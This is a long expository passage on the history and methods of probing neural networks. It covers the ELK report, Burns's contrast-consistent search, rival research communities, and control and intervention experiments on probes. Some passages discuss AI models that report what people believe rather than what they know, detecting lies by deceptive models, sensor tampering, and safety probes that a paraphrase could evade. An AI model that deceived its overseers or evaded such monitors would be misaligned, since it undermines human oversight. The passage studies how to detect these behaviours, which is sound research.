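### The sources of the ELK report

Christiano and colleagues find earlier versions of their problem in AI safety theory. They give significant credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers had studied ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts in a machine's model of the world with those in a person's. They also discuss earlier work on systems that tamper with their own sensors. They say that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a safety theorist, had discussed essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator.

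Christiano and colleagues include a short appendix on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its output. They cite work by Cammarata and colleagues, from the Circuits project, which analyzed image classifiers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that with enough understanding of a network, researchers could "read off" what it knows. In the easiest case, a single neuron would represent whether the diamond is in the room. Even then, they note, researchers might instead have found a neuron that represents whether a person thinks the diamond is there.

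In harder cases, "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state. A reporter powerful enough to compute that function may also be powerful enough to "make up" the structure researchers are looking for. Two years earlier, Hewitt and Liang had proposed control tasks for a similar problem with flexible probes, but the ELK report does not mention their work.

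Control tasks would have solved only part of the problem. They can reveal that a reporter has enough capacity to produce an answer of its own, but not whether a small reporter tracks the diamond or what people will believe about it. People's beliefs may be easy to find, because a predictor that must predict what people do probably already contains a model of those beliefs. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in another appendix.

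The text of the ELK report mentions no study of grammar, and none of its arguments depends on one. Probing may still have influenced the report. By 2021 it was common in machine learning to attach an extra classifier to a network's internal layers, as Alain and Bengio had done with image classifiers, and researchers often don't cite familiar tools.

### Burns's argument from syntax and sentiment

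In 2022, Collin Burns proposed a plan that relied much more on experience with real networks. He and three colleagues had developed contrast-consistent search, a method that uses a model's activations, without labels, to classify statements as true or false. He wrote separately about how it might contribute to safety. Burns considered his problem similar to the one in the ELK report but dropped the worst-case standard. He wanted to exploit whatever structure trained networks have.

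Burns was concerned with future language models that contain more knowledge than people have. If developers trained a model on dated news articles until it could predict future news very well, the model would in some sense contain knowledge that nobody has. Training it on people's ratings of its answers would not reliably bring that knowledge out, since the raters could not tell which answers were right.

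Burns argued that researchers could find the knowledge anyway. Networks learn features that help with their task, such as edges in image networks, or syntax and sentiment in language models. Truth should be useful too, because a text that has been true so far will probably stay true, so a model that keeps track of this can predict the rest better. Burns added that learned features often have a simple form, possibly a single direction, and that truth has a logical property that very few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false. A search for features with this property might therefore find truth without any labeled statements.

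The grammar studies support part of the first step, but most of them did not test Burns's assumption that models learn syntactic features because they are useful. The sentiment neuron fits his explanation better, although it came from a network trained only on product reviews.

To support the claim about simple form, Burns cited the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", along with evidence on sentiment. He also cited linear probes from computer vision, where researchers routinely use them to test whether a network trained without labels separates the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He did not discuss the probes for parts of speech and parse trees, or the criticisms of them.

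The comparison with grammar is weaker for facts that don't depend on what people say. English usage determines whether "dogs" is plural, so a model that has learned what English speakers would say has learned the fact itself. But a model can learn what people say about a drug without learning whether the drug works. Training rewards the model for predicting text, and if most people who write about the drug are wrong, a feature for popular opinion may predict that text better than a feature for the truth.

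Burns recognised this problem. He guessed that current models represent roughly what a person would call true and nothing more, but that a far more capable model might also represent what the model itself takes to be true. To encourage this, developers could show the model a series of very hard questions with correct answers. A good predictor should continue with correct answers, and Burns argued that it would then need to keep track of what is true. He conceded that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, like MuZero, which plays games at a superhuman level but does not use language.

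If a model has only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them and would need little information to pick the right one. Each bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can halve the list, so three bits are enough for eight candidates. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits. Researchers could get a bit, for example, by looking at questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these, a feature for what a person would say should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%. This test works only if people know that they don't know the answers, because if they are confidently wrong, both features will be close to 0% or 100%.

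Burns was careful to separate this plan from the results he already had. He wrote that the experiments with contrast-consistent search did not show that

- future models will represent truth in a simple way when people do not know the answer;
- existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- the method can distinguish what a model believes from what a person would say;
- it can recover knowledge that people lack;
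- it can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive, for example in the negotiation game Diplomacy;
- it is ready for practical use.

A safety application would need most of the items on this list. The experiments covered existing models and questions that people can answer. Anything beyond that depended on the argument about useful features.

One critic replied that even if a model represents the truth, the plan also requires the truth to be simpler to decode than whatever answer would score best in training. The critic thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave a probability of about 75% to 80% to his own hypothesis, that future models will represent truth much as current ones represent features that correlate with it. Most of that probability came from a qualification he had included, that developers could easily modify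 a model to make this true. He expected truth in future models to resemble sentiment in current ones, and asked the critic to name a specific difference.

### Two research communities

Others besides Burns drew on vision research and passed over the grammar probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that came to study the same language models by different routes. One was the NLP researchers who had developed grammar probes and published mainly at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. The other grew out of computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits project in 2020 to distinguish its work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision and were then the dominant interpretability method in vision. In 2021, after some of the project's researchers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic,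 the work shifted to language models, which other researchers had been probing for years.

Many in this second group came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know the group was growing, while popular guides for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022, after the main wave of grammar probing.

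Activation patching shows how earlier work could go uncredited. In this technique, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, credited a 2022 paper with the technique in a popular guide. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

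The friction became public in 2023, after a team that included Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks published a paper on representation engineering, which looks for directions that correspond to concepts and uses them to control a model. Belinkov welcomed the paper as important work but complained on social media that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, also joked in 2023 that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing".

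Belinkov's complaint concerns what one paper acknowledged. It does not establish whether the researchers knew the earlier work and left it out or developed similar methods independently. A missing citation also does not show that a result is wrong, although a missing baseline can make a result look stronger than it is.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both contributed to the NLP research whose neglect they report. They thank Belinkov for his feedback, along with Olah and Nanda from the other community. They admit that their history relies on events barely two years old. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and professional networks rather than by method. This rule is bound to produce two socially separate groups, however similar their work. Their evidence about dates and places of publication is easier to check and does not depend on the rule.

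Barez and colleagues give a milder account, in which researchers in NLP and vision asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but often treated their work as separate until it converged under the name of mechanistic interpretability. They also include earlier work, for example Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how the internal state of a small recurrent network changed as it read a sentence word by word. They trace sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse representations of data. In this account, probing is one of several precursors of mechanistic interpretability. The two histories agree on the main sequence of events, but they are not independent, because Saphra co-wrote both and she and Wiegreffe thank Barez in theirs.

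Both accounts trace mechanistic interpretability, as a named research programme, to the Circuits work on images. Researchers in the programme later adopted linear probes and sparse autoencoders to study language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probing also apply to these methods, including the lack of evidence that the network uses what the method finds.

### Which assumptions each agenda needed

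The ELK report and Burns's plan relate quite differently to the seven assumptions that lead from a probe's score to a model's belief.

| Assumption | ELK report | Burns's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training creates structured knowledge | Needed; reached by a separate argument about accurate prediction | Needed; borrowed from findings on syntax, sentiment and images |
| 2. The score reflects the network, not the probe | Treated as a problem; reinvented as the worry about made-up structure | Needed; approached by removing the labels |
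| 3. The network uses what the probe reads | Needed; written into the criteria for knowledge | Needed; inferred from usefulness |
| 4. The property has a simple form | Not assumed | Needed; borrowed from word vectors, sentiment and vision |
| 5. A probe works where people cannot supply labels | The central problem; reached from safety theory | Needed; approached through logical consistency |
| 6. The probe reads the model's belief, not popular opinion | The central problem; reached from safety theory | Needed; shared with the ELK report and left for later work |
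| 7. The reading stays valid as models grow | Demanded of any solution | Needed; extrapolated from current models |

Christiano and colleagues took so little from probing partly because they refused to rely on how networks usually turn out. They did not even assume that a translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones exists. In a footnote, they admitted they could not specify the functions involved, "or even why we should expect them to exist". No amount of success with grammar probes would have met their standard, because they could always imagine a network in which information about the diamond is harder to find than information about grammar.

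Christiano and colleagues treat the third assumption more strictly than most early probing studies did. Their informal criteria for saying that a model knows a fact require, among other things, that some feature of its computation be reliably correlated with the fact and that this correlation be the cause of the model's better performance. A probe's score is evidence only of the correlation. But they use these criteria to judge imagined examples, in which they can stipulate the cause, and they say that they do not know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary case.

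Burns instead reasoned that if a model learned a feature because it was useful, the model presumably uses it. But a decodable property may be present for some other reason, as sentence length was in the averaged word vectors that Adi and colleagues probed. Removing the labels leaves a similar gap in the second assumption. A search without labels cannot memorise them, but its consistency rule does not single out truth, because in popular opinion, too, a statement tends to count as true and its negation as false.

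The sixth assumption has hardly any counterpart in the grammar studies. A probe for parts of speech succeeds when it agrees with the linguists who labelled the words, and no one asks whether the network itself classifies them differently. With beliefs, a human simulator would also agree with the labellers, so agreement is not enough. Burns could therefore take encouraging results from probing on the first and fourth assumptions, but no method for the sixth. Probing could have helped more with the second, because NLP researchers had already begun to measure how much a probe learns by itself, but neither Burns nor Christiano and colleagues used those measurements in their arguments.

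## Control experiments on how much of the result comes from the probe

By the time safety researchers became interested in reading beliefs from activations, NLP researchers had several ways to check how much of a probe's score came from the trained network. The simplest was to train the same probe on an untrained network.

### Untrained networks

A network has random parameters before training. A researcher can freeze those parameters and probe the network as usual. If the probe does as well on this network as on the trained one, training did not create whatever the probe relies on.

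Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tried this on recurrent networks with two tagging tasks. The first was part of speech, with 45 possible tags. The second was the supertag, a label for how a word combines with its neighbours, with 1,327 possibilities. Supertags settle much of a sentence's parse, so they depend more on context. The probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and Zhang and Bowman varied how many labelled sentences it learned from. For comparison, they also gave each word its own most common tag, which takes no network at all. These are the accuracies in percent, using the better of each network's two upper layers:

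| | Parts of speech, all labels | Parts of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Best language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained network came within about three points of the best language model on parts of speech and eight points on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it fell more than 20 points behind on both tasks and did worse than looking up each word's most common tag.

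Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which combinations of words go with which tag. Even a recurrent network with random parameters usually produces different activations for different word sequences, so information about the neighbouring words survives in scrambled form. A probe can learn the combinations from this information, given enough examples. To test their suspicion, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single activation. Probes on untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. Training had apparently made nearby words harder to read from the activations and grammar easier to read.

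The training task mattered too. When the probe was trained on all the labeled data, networks trained to reproduce their input sentence did worse than the untrained network on parts of speech. A two-way language model trained on one million sentences did better than a translation network trained on five million and a skip-thought network trained on 63 million. Zhang and Bowman kept the type of text and the network design much the same, so these comparisons are better evidence that predicting words teaches grammar than a high score from a single finished model would be.

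They also found that even in untrained networks, probes identified parts of speech more accurately from the first layer (about 94%) than from the second (about 90%). The network's architecture alone can therefore produce part of the difference between layers that earlier studies had found in trained models.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked a similar question about sentence vectors. They used random encoders to combine pretrained word vectors into a sentence vector. The simplest encoder multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. Two others were recurrent networks with random parameters. They trained only a logistic regression on the sentence vector. They compared the random encoders with two trained ones: InferSent, which needs a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and skip-thought, which had taken about a month to train.

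On ten practical tasks, such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. Skip-thought was 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, but the comparison was not entirely fair because Skip-thought used older word vectors. The random encoders did well partly because they had 4,096 dimensions, while a plain average of the word vectors had only 300. Spreading data over many more dimensions, even at random, makes it easier for a linear classifier to separate the classes. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommended comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size.

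The gap was wider for properties that depend on word order. A probe for whether two adjacent words in a sentence had been swapped was right 50% of the time on averaged word vectors, which is chance, compared with 63% on the best random encoder and 69% on skip-thought. For the tense of the main verb, the figures were 84%, 87% and 90%. Most of the information the tense probe used was already in the word vectors, which is unsurprising because English usually marks tense on the verb.

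According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's summary of the two studies, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. The reported scores support a narrower claim. Untrained or random encoders scored higher than trained ones at identifying words, and higher than some trained encoders on some other tasks, but the best of the trained networks still did better on grammar.

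A probe's score should be compared with the score available without training before it is read as evidence for the first assumption, that training creates structured knowledge. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy, and 94% was available without training, then training added only three points. But this comparison understates what training did when labels are plentiful. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the main effect of training was to arrange the information so that a probe could learn the tags from a few hundred sentences instead of tens of thousands.

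### Control tasks and selectivity

Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can do without anything the network learned in training. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the trained network but change the labels. A program randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, with common tags more likely, and the word keeps that tag throughout the probe's training and test sentences. For example, "river" might always be labeled an adverb and "eat" a plural noun.

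No rule of grammar helps with these labels. The probe has to recognise each word from its activation and remember the tag that goes with it. It can do no better than chance on words it has never seen, so the highest possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

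They tested several probes on the first upper layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes tag parts of speech with almost the same accuracy. But the large probe could also memorise arbitrary tags for nearly all the words, so it could have memorised much of the real tagging too. Even the linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary tags right, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorisation. Smaller hidden layers and fewer training sentences helped limit memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular method for this at the time, but it did not reliably help.

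On harder tasks, high selectivity comes with lower accuracy. When the probe had to find each word's head in the parse tree, Hewitt and Liang's control task assigned each word the same answer wherever it appeared, which was either itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. The counterpart of a linear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity alone does not show whether its extra accuracy comes from memorisation or from information about the tree that a simpler probe cannot extract.

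In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large probe detected the plural ending and the signs of a name, then combined them itself. If they are right, the probe constructed the plural proper noun category, and a researcher might have wrongly attributed it to ELMo.

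Control tasks also complicate comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first upper layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so it may have contributed more to the probe's accuracy there. On an untrained network, the same probe reached 96.3%, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

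Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's results gives the linear probe's control accuracy: about 76% on the untrained network, 71% on ELMo's first upper layer and 65% on its second. Control accuracy cannot measure the probe alone, because it changed with the representation while the probe stayed the same.

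*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe got 74% of randomly assigned tags right, about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the study had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that nothing in the network can help predict random tags, so any accuracy on them must come from the probe.

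### Counting the bits

Hewitt and Liang had to try many probe sizes to find selective probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that itself accounts for the probe's size or the amount of data needed to train it.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations for a set of words. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99. With 45 equally likely tags and no probe, each label takes about 5.5 bits. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so a fair count must include the bits needed to send it to him.

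In one version, the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until all the labels have arrived. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

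where the sum covers all later labels, and each probability comes from a probe that has not yet seen the label.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two classes, and sending the first 100 takes 100 bits. On one network, a probe trained on those 100 labels gives every remaining correct answer a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.15 bits per label, so the whole message takes about 237 bits. On another network, the probe gives each class a probability of 0.5 until it has been trained on 500 labels and only then reaches 0.9, so the message takes about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first network's activations made the labels much easier to learn. Zhang and Bowman had seen the same kind of difference when they cut the number of labelled sentences.

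In the other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's parameters as well as the labels, and more precise parameters take more bits to send. Training minimises the total number of bits and removes units that add more bits than they save.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tasks and a large probe. The online code gave these lengths, in thousands of bits:

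| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, control task | Code length, parts of speech | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First upper layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second upper layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the bottom layer, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real part-of-speech tags, but the arbitrary tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. On the first upper layer, they took more than five times as many. The variational code led to similar conclusions and also showed that the arbitrary tags needed a larger probe. On the first upper layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the arbitrary tags kept 272 and 260.

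Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random starting point, the probe was more accurate on the first upper layer than on the second, and with another it was less accurate. The two layers' code lengths differed clearly with both starting points. On the bottom layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of ten probe designs, while code lengths were shorter for the real tags in all ten.

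Voita and Titov then replaced ELMo's upper layers with random ones. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), encoding the labels took 381,000 bits from the words alone, 365,000 from the first random layer and 212,000 from the first trained layer, so random mixing of context helped very little. It helped a good deal for parts of speech, where the corresponding figures were 462,000, 294,000 and 192,000 bits. The evidence that training matters is thus stronger for semantic roles than for parts of speech, the property that researchers had probed most often. By the variational code, however, the links between pronouns and what they refer to took slightly more bits to encode from ELMo's trained second layer than from the random one.

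### Whether activations can contain more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that much of this effort to restrain probes was misguided. If probing asks how much information activations contain about a property, they wrote, the natural measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R is the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe can only give an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, because it may not use all the information in the activation. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the network encodes a property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn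 the task from activations only if they contain the information.

The next step is short. As Alain and Bengio had noted for layers, processing cannot add information, so for a sentence S

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, one could therefore recover the sentence from its activations, and by the same rule

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

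BERT's activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so must those of an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from either network, and the experiment would measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives each word one fixed label, so the best solution is a lookup table. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, even though people who know a language have memorised many words.

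"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposed a different baseline, which measures how much the activations add to what the word alone reveals. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and one on fixed word vectors reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. For the type of grammatical link between a word and its head, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the initial uncertainty. The paper concluded that parts of speech are not very informative to probe for.

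But in languages such as Turkish, BERT did worse than the fixed vectors on parts of speech. According to the theory, this is impossible, because the word, and therefore its fixed vector, can be recovered from BERT's activation. Pimentel and colleagues explained that the activation contained the information, but their probes had too little data to learn to extract it.

The usual reply is that what matters is how easily a property can be extracted from a network's activations, since later layers also have limited means of extracting it. An encrypted document, for example, contains all the information in the original, but nobody without the key can use it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this point and recommended that researchers focus on ease of extraction, though they thought it still lacked a rigorous definition. They saw the ability to reveal easily extracted structure as the real advantage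 of a simple probe.

Voita and Titov's code length is one measure of how easily a probe can extract information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposed another, a version of mutual information for an observer who has limited data and may have a wrong model of the world. Processing can increase the information such an observer can use, so a network's activations can be more informative to the observer than the input text.

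The argument also applies to probes for truth. Because the facts about Paris are fixed, the words "Paris is the capital of France" are enough to determine the sentence's label. A probe that encoded enough geography could label it correctly from any activation that preserves the words, including one from an untrained network. A truth probe's success is therefore evidence about a language model only if the probe could not have determined the labels from the words alone. Few probes encode any geography, but one with a large hidden layer and many labelled examples can learn that certain names tend to occur in true sentences.

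### The same controls in safety research

Control tasks are still in use. Barez and colleagues treat them as a separate topic in their 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, and two other works from that year show how researchers have adapted them.

The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone, the shortcut that worried the researchers most. To measure how well a probe can predict labels from position, one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with position in place of word identity.

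*Refit the Probe* (2026) examines networks that perform small formal tasks, including parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even). Its control swaps whole runs of labels between sequences. On parity, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while the control probes were between 49.8% and 50.2% accurate, practically at chance.

That number is not comparable to the linear probe's selectivity of 26 points on ELMo, though it looks far better. Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels follow a rule, since each word always has the same tag, so a probe that memorises the training examples does well on new sentences. When labels move at random from one sequence to another, memorising them doesn't help on new sequences, and even a huge probe should score near chance. Such a control can reveal a mistake in the experiment or a regularity that survives the shuffling, such as position, but it cannot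 show that the probe was too simple to learn the task by itself. Two papers are too few to tell how common either kind of control is in safety research, but they show that "selectivity" now refers to tests of quite different strictness.

The most important shortcut for a safety detector is often the wording. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise harmful requests. Most of the harmful examples mention bombs or poison, while the harmless ones are about cooking and travel. A classifier that only counts words might do just as well as the probe. If so, the probe's high AUROC would be no evidence that the model represents harm, and a criminal could evade the probe with a careful paraphrase. Word counts are the natural baseline for this probe, as fixed word vectors were for Pimentel and colleagues. A stricter test would include harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill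 a frozen computer program, and harmful requests without them. Deception probes need a similar test, because instructions to lie can leave traces in the wording of a prompt or an answer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Saphra and Wiegreffe treat as probes without labels, raise the same questions. Without labels, a control task has nothing to shuffle, but an untrained network is still a useful comparison. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that untrained networks preserve word identity well, so an SAE trained on one could plausibly produce features that respond to particular words, which people would find easy to name. Easily named features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the network learned.

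Where labels do exist, the obvious baseline for an SAE is a linear probe on the same activations. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so by the rule Pimentel and colleagues used, the features cannot contain more information about harm or deception than the activation does. They usually contain somewhat less, because an SAE reproduces activations imperfectly. Any advantage must again come from making the information easier to extract, for example if a detector built on SAE features needs fewer labelled examples or works better on unfamiliar prompts. Training a linear probe on the same examples and testing it on the same prompts would show whether the SAE has this advantage. This comparison cannot be made when an SAE is used to find properties that nobody has thought to label, which is its most distinctive use.

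## Intervention experiments on whether the network uses what a probe reads

Imagine a tiny network that chooses between "is" and "are". Its activation has only two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and b is always a copy of a. The network computes

score for "are" = 1·a + 0·b

and chooses "are" if the score is positive. A probe that reads only b identifies plural subjects perfectly. But if a researcher sets b to 0, the network goes on choosing exactly the same verbs, because it multiplies b by zero anyway. Setting a to 0 would leave it with no basis for a choice.

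The controls in the previous section would not catch this. The probe on b is too simple to have memorised much, and if the copy came from training, an untrained network would not have it. To test the third of the seven assumptions, that the network uses what the probe reads, researchers have to intervene by changing activations during a run, then observe the output.

### Correcting verb errors with a probe

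Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried this on the recurrent language model that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on subject-verb agreement. They first trained probes to predict, at each word of a sentence, whether the main verb should be singular or plural. A probe on the upper layer's memory cell, which carries information from word to word, was 91% accurate on average when the network went on to choose the right verb form, but only 65% accurate when it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the network got wrong, the record of the subject's number was already poor just after the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

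They therefore intervened at the subject. They stopped the network there, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and moved the activation slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a linear probe p = σ(w·h + b), the change has the form

h′ = h + η(z − p)w

where z is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 if it should be singular, and η sets the size of the step. With their η of 0.5, a probe that gave a plural subject a probability of only 0.3 would add 0.35 times w to the activation. The network then read the rest of the sentence without further interference.

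One of the sentences was "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The network originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction, "suggests" was clearly more probable, mainly because the probability of "suggest" had fallen. The probabilities of the words in between hardly changed. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain was three more correct verbs. The nonsense set was nine times as large, and its gain was 18 more correct verbs.

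The intervention was evidence that a change along the probe's direction can affect a choice several words later. It was not a way to improve the network's grammar, because the researchers supplied the right answer in every case. The direction also changed over the course of the sentence. Probes trained on activations at the subject did badly on the words in the middle, while probes trained on the middle words worked fairly well on one another's positions. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network stores grammatical number in at least two forms, one near the subject and one for the stretch before the verb, so a single direction for "plural" would miss one of them.

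### Information the task does not need

Real networks also contain information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by changing the training data instead of the activations. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one group, they used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart. They trained a second group on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense on new sentences.

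In one network design, a probe for tense was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after training in which tense was useless. For the number of the subject, the accuracies were 79.5% and 78.8%, and in both cases guessing would have been right half the time.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started the same design from random vectors and trained it on all the data, the probe's accuracy on tense was 61.4% instead of 82.5%. But even with random vectors, probes did about equally well whether or not tense had varied in training.

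A network trained only on past-tense verbs might react unusually to present-tense ones, and a probe could pick up that reaction instead of a record of tense. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial task that avoids this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string "followed" from the first if it began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units preserved less of this information, which suggests that a network may keep irrelevant details because it has spare capacity.

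The large models that safety researchers study have a lot of capacity to represent information. A probe that detects when a statement is false may therefore be reading something the model computed while predicting text but did not use.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from a network's activations instead of correcting it. If the network uses the property, deleting it should make the network worse at its task. They tested this on the smaller version of BERT, whose task is to predict words.

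To delete a property, they trained a linear probe and removed the direction it used. With one direction w, the formula is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The invented nouns and verbs from the first section show the effect. There, w was (2, −2):

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| eat | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| table | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| carry | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) |

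"River" and "eat" now have the same activation, so no probe can classify one as a noun and the other as a verb. But the deletion has also erased every other difference between these two words, although "river" and "table" still differ.

In a real network, a second probe can usually find the property again along other directions. The procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, therefore trains a new probe on what remains and deletes its directions too, repeating this until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. With 45 part-of-speech tags, each round removes up to 45 directions.

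Deleting so many directions could damage a network regardless of what they represented, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the damaged network the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the damage.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This was easy because the words were visible in its input. The results in percent were:

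| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
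| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. The information resembles copy b in the toy network, at least for the last step of BERT's computation, the only step the experiment tested. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage caused by deleting it, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

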